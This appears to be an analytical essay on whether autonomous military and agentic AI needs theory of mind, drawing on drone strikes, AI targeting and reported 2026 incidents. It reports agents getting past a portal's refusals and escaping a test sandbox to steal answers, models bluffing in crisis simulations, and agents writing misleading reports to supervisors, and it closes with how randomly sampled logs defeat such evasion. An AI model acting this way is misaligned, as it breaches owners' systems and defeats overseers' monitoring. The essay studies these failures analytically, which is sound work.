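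In war, people try to deceive machines, so military missions ought to provide the best evidence for the claim that AI needs theory of mind and self-awareness to carry out missions without humans. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian airfields with small drones in Operation Spiderweb. James and Brahimi (2025), in *How AI with ‘nurtured consciousness’ could transform warfare*, write that when Russian jamming cut off satellite navigation and radio, the drones carried on using built-in sensors and programmed decisions.

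The drones' autonomy covered only the "last mile". Ukraine's security service had spent about a year and a half preparing the attack and had hidden the drones in lorries to bring them close to the airfields. Its planners needed theory of mind to judge what Russian guards would find suspicious, but the drones could find parked aircraft without it.

AI also helps staff to plan strikes. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) that the American targeting system Smart Maven made targeting five times faster, and that adding Claude made it another ten times faster. He says this speed made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. He does not compare the accuracy of these strikes with that of strikes planned more slowly, or explain how closely people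 examined each target.

How closely people check a system's proposals matters. Lacey mentions reports that commanders had 20 seconds to decide on targets proposed by Lavender, an Israeli system. *+972 Magazine* published that figure in 2024, along with a claim that officers knew that about 10% of Lavender's choices were mistaken. The Israeli army replied that its analysts must verify every target independently. If the report is right, the system was close to unsupervised even though a human approved each attack, because 20 seconds is hardly enough time to find out who someone is.

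Lacey expects general AI to take over the opening battles of future wars completely, because any side that waits for a human decision will lose. Officers' only order to the machine would be a written "commander's intent", which might run to tens of thousands of pages. The machine would have no moral concerns of its own, so officers would have to include those in the order too.

His plan would largely replace a theory of mind with written instructions. It extends the idea of an order that people and machines can both check, but Brutzman's orders were a few lines long so that an officer could understand them. Nobody could check tens of thousands of pages for every gap. The forecast is also in tension with Lacey's definition of general AI as able to do every cognitive task at least as well as people can. Working out what a commander means is one of those tasks, so a machine that needs everything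 in writing would not meet his definition.

The enemy's thinking matters again at the end of his story, where he admits that a side that has lost the machine battle may refuse to accept defeat, and that soldiers would then have to fight on the ground. A planner that counts only destroyed targets could win every exchange without predicting that refusal.

### Modelling the enemy's fear and honour

James and Brahimi want military AI to predict that sort of refusal. They argue that shame, fear, honour and memory shape what commanders do, and that a system that ignores these will misread its enemies. They call what such a system lacks "nurtured consciousness", and distinguish it from the "taught" kind, which consists of facts and procedures. Neither term refers to subjective experience in their article. A machine would acquire nurtured consciousness from memoirs, religious texts and histories,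 and would use it to simulate how an adversary reasons. James is a founding partner of BOKA Capital, which invests in military AI companies, so he stands to gain if armies accept this argument.

Their best example is a Chinese commander whom the 1979 war with Vietnam has made cautious in mountains. A system trained on Chinese memoirs might expect this caution, while one trained on tank counts would not. But an officer aged 60 in 2025 was about 14 during that war. He may have learned this caution from his teachers or not at all, and a system that expected it of every Chinese commander would be stereotyping. A behaviour model based on how this particular officer had moved his troops in mountain exercises could easily predict his actions better.

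James and Brahimi propose testing such systems' predictions against what adversaries actually do, which is the right test, but they report no results. Wars are rare and differ greatly, so it would be hard to collect enough cases. Even a good result would show only that modelling an enemy's history improves predictions, not that a mission requires it.

They also hope that understanding adversaries will prevent unintended escalation. "AI Arms and Influence" (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, gives reason for doubt. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises, where no lives were at stake. The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and assessed their own abilities before acting. They also signalled intentions that they did not mean to carry out. None of them ever chose to give way or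 withdraw, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The models had a theory of mind, but they used it to compete.

US Army researchers have tried language models in a more modest role, as planning staff. In "COA-GPT" (2024), Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich had a model propose several plans within seconds from a description of the mission, terrain and forces. A commander could then comment on a plan and have the model revise it. The researchers tested the plans in a military scenario built in the game StarCraft II. The commander's comments provide much of the information that the model would otherwise need a theory of mind to infer.

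James Johnson, a scholar of strategy, doubts that machines could do without that commander. "Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines" (2022) argues that AI cannot reliably replace people in understanding a strategic situation or in making the predictions and judgements that strategy depends on. The OODA loop is a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which Lacey thinks will soon run too fast for people. Johnson would answer that speed is of little use to a commander who has misunderstood the situation.

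Johnson wrote before ChatGPT existed, and language models have since become much better at reasoning about people. Their failures at open-ended research suggest that he is still partly right about judgement. But judgement is much broader than theory of mind. It includes noticing that a plan has stopped working, which the Princeton agents did badly even without an adversary. Johnson and Lacey disagree about almost everything else, but both conclude that AI makes it more important for officers to understand war.

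### Agents that went beyond their authority

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases in which its agents acted without authorisation. In the most serious case involving a government, an agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was looking for information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*.

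TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the portal refused some of the agent's requests on 18 June, and that the agent then got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI discovered this nearly eight weeks later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models for misbehaviour. It informed the government on 10 September. The portal held national statistics and no patients' records.

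In July, OpenAI admitted that agents had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #178* that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

In both cases the agents planned a way past an obstacle and kept working towards the goal, which is much of what a mission requires. These incidents are therefore evidence against the claim that an agent needs an adequate grasp of other people to carry out a plan. They may support the claim that an agent without that grasp should not be left to act alone, depending on why the agents overstepped.

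The agent may not have worked out what people expected. Software refuses requests for many reasons, including a mistyped address, an expired link and a busy server. Getting past such errors is part of an agent's job, and it may have treated the portal's refusal as one more of them, whereas a person would ask who had blocked access and why. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought the message was plain. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, quote him as saying that the agent "didn’t accept no for an answer".

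Alternatively, the agent may have understood what the user intended and given it no weight. Mowshowitz takes this view of OpenAI's models. He argues that they want to complete tasks even by methods they know the user did not intend and had tried to block, and he blames training that rewards such behaviour. This explanation fits the Hugging Face case better than the Medicare one, because a sealed test environment is hard to mistake for a technical fault. Still, the agent's actions alone cannot prove what it had inferred.

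The third possibility is that the instructions were unclear. OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" fits all three explanations, and the public accounts do not give the agent's exact instructions. Perhaps nobody wrote that it should use only public pages, something a human researcher would not need to be told. The first and third explanations overlap because almost any instruction is unclear to a system that does not know what people take for granted.

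Experiments could separate them by repeating the task in a copy of the portal:

| Explanation | Ask the agent whether the owner would object | State the limit outright | Give people the same instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did not infer what people expected | It often answers wrongly | It stays within the limit | They stay within the limit |
| It inferred this and gave it no weight | It answers correctly | It still goes past the limit | They stay within the limit |
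| Its instructions were unclear | Its answers vary | It stays within the limit | Some of them also go past it |

The first column needs careful interpretation. If asked, a leading model of 2026 would very probably say that a government objects to strangers in its servers. That would not show that the agent had drawn this conclusion while it was working, because models can identify what someone believes but fail to use that information until a prompt reminds them. Researchers could test this by telling the agent to write down who imposed a restriction before trying to pass it. The first explanation would gain support if the overstepping then largely stopped, and the second would gain support if the agent wrote "the owner does not want this" and went ahead.

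On long tasks, it is harder to tell why an agent broke a rule. The Princeton agents broke rules that were explicit and easy to understand. They may have disregarded the rules, or they may have forgotten them over six days, much as the early Fermat teams lost track of their project. Repeating the rules at every step would help an agent that forgets them but do little for one that disregards them.

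Only the first explanation supports the claim that an agent needs a theory of mind to act alone. If the second is right, an agent that understood people better would overstep just as readily, and its designers would have to change its goals. OpenAI seems to recognise the difference. *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its next major model, lists understanding what users intend and restraining its own behaviour as separate improvements, and describes a new test modelled on the Hugging Face incident.

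Even under the first explanation, a theory of mind is only one remedy. OpenAI could have limited the test agent to a list of approved sites, or made it stop at the first refusal. These rules would have protected the portal whatever the agent understood, but an agent that stops at every expired link gets little done. Understanding why people put up barriers would let it tell deliberate barriers from accidental ones.

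### Deception

An agent that understands minds better can also mislead them more easily. If it can predict what its supervisor will believe after reading a report, it can choose the report that hides a mistake. In experiments by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 was already better than people at giving characters false beliefs. The researchers had asked it to do this, but it would have the same skill if they had not.

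Thilo Hagendorff measured a simple form of deception in "Deception abilities emerged in large language models" (2024). His tasks included misdirecting a burglar who asks where the valuables are. GPT-4 chose the misleading answer in 99% of the simple cases. In harder cases, the other person expected a lie, so GPT-4 had to reason about what that person thought it would do. It succeeded 71% of the time when it reasoned step by step. Most people would also lie to a burglar, so the result shows that GPT-4 is able to deceive, not that it has a bad character.

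An agent can deceive its supervisors without a theory of mind. If they have always accepted reports that end with "all checks passed", it can learn to write that sentence without representing what they believe. This habit fails when circumstances change, such as when a new supervisor asks for the test results. An agent that models the supervisor can prepare false results in advance.

The danger depends on an agent's goals as well as its understanding. A theory of mind is mostly a benefit in an agent that respects its limits, but it helps an agent that knowingly ignores them avoid detection. In July 2026, Mowshowitz thought the models were not yet trying very hard to hide what they did, but expected this to change.

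Supervisors can reduce the advantage an agent gets from understanding them by being unpredictable. Suppose an agent oversteps in five of the 100 entries in its log, and the supervisor has time to read ten. If the supervisor always reads the last ten, an agent that knows this can overstep earlier and never be caught. If the supervisor picks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is about 42%, however well the agent understands the supervisor. The log has to be accurate, though, so the agent must not be able to edit it.
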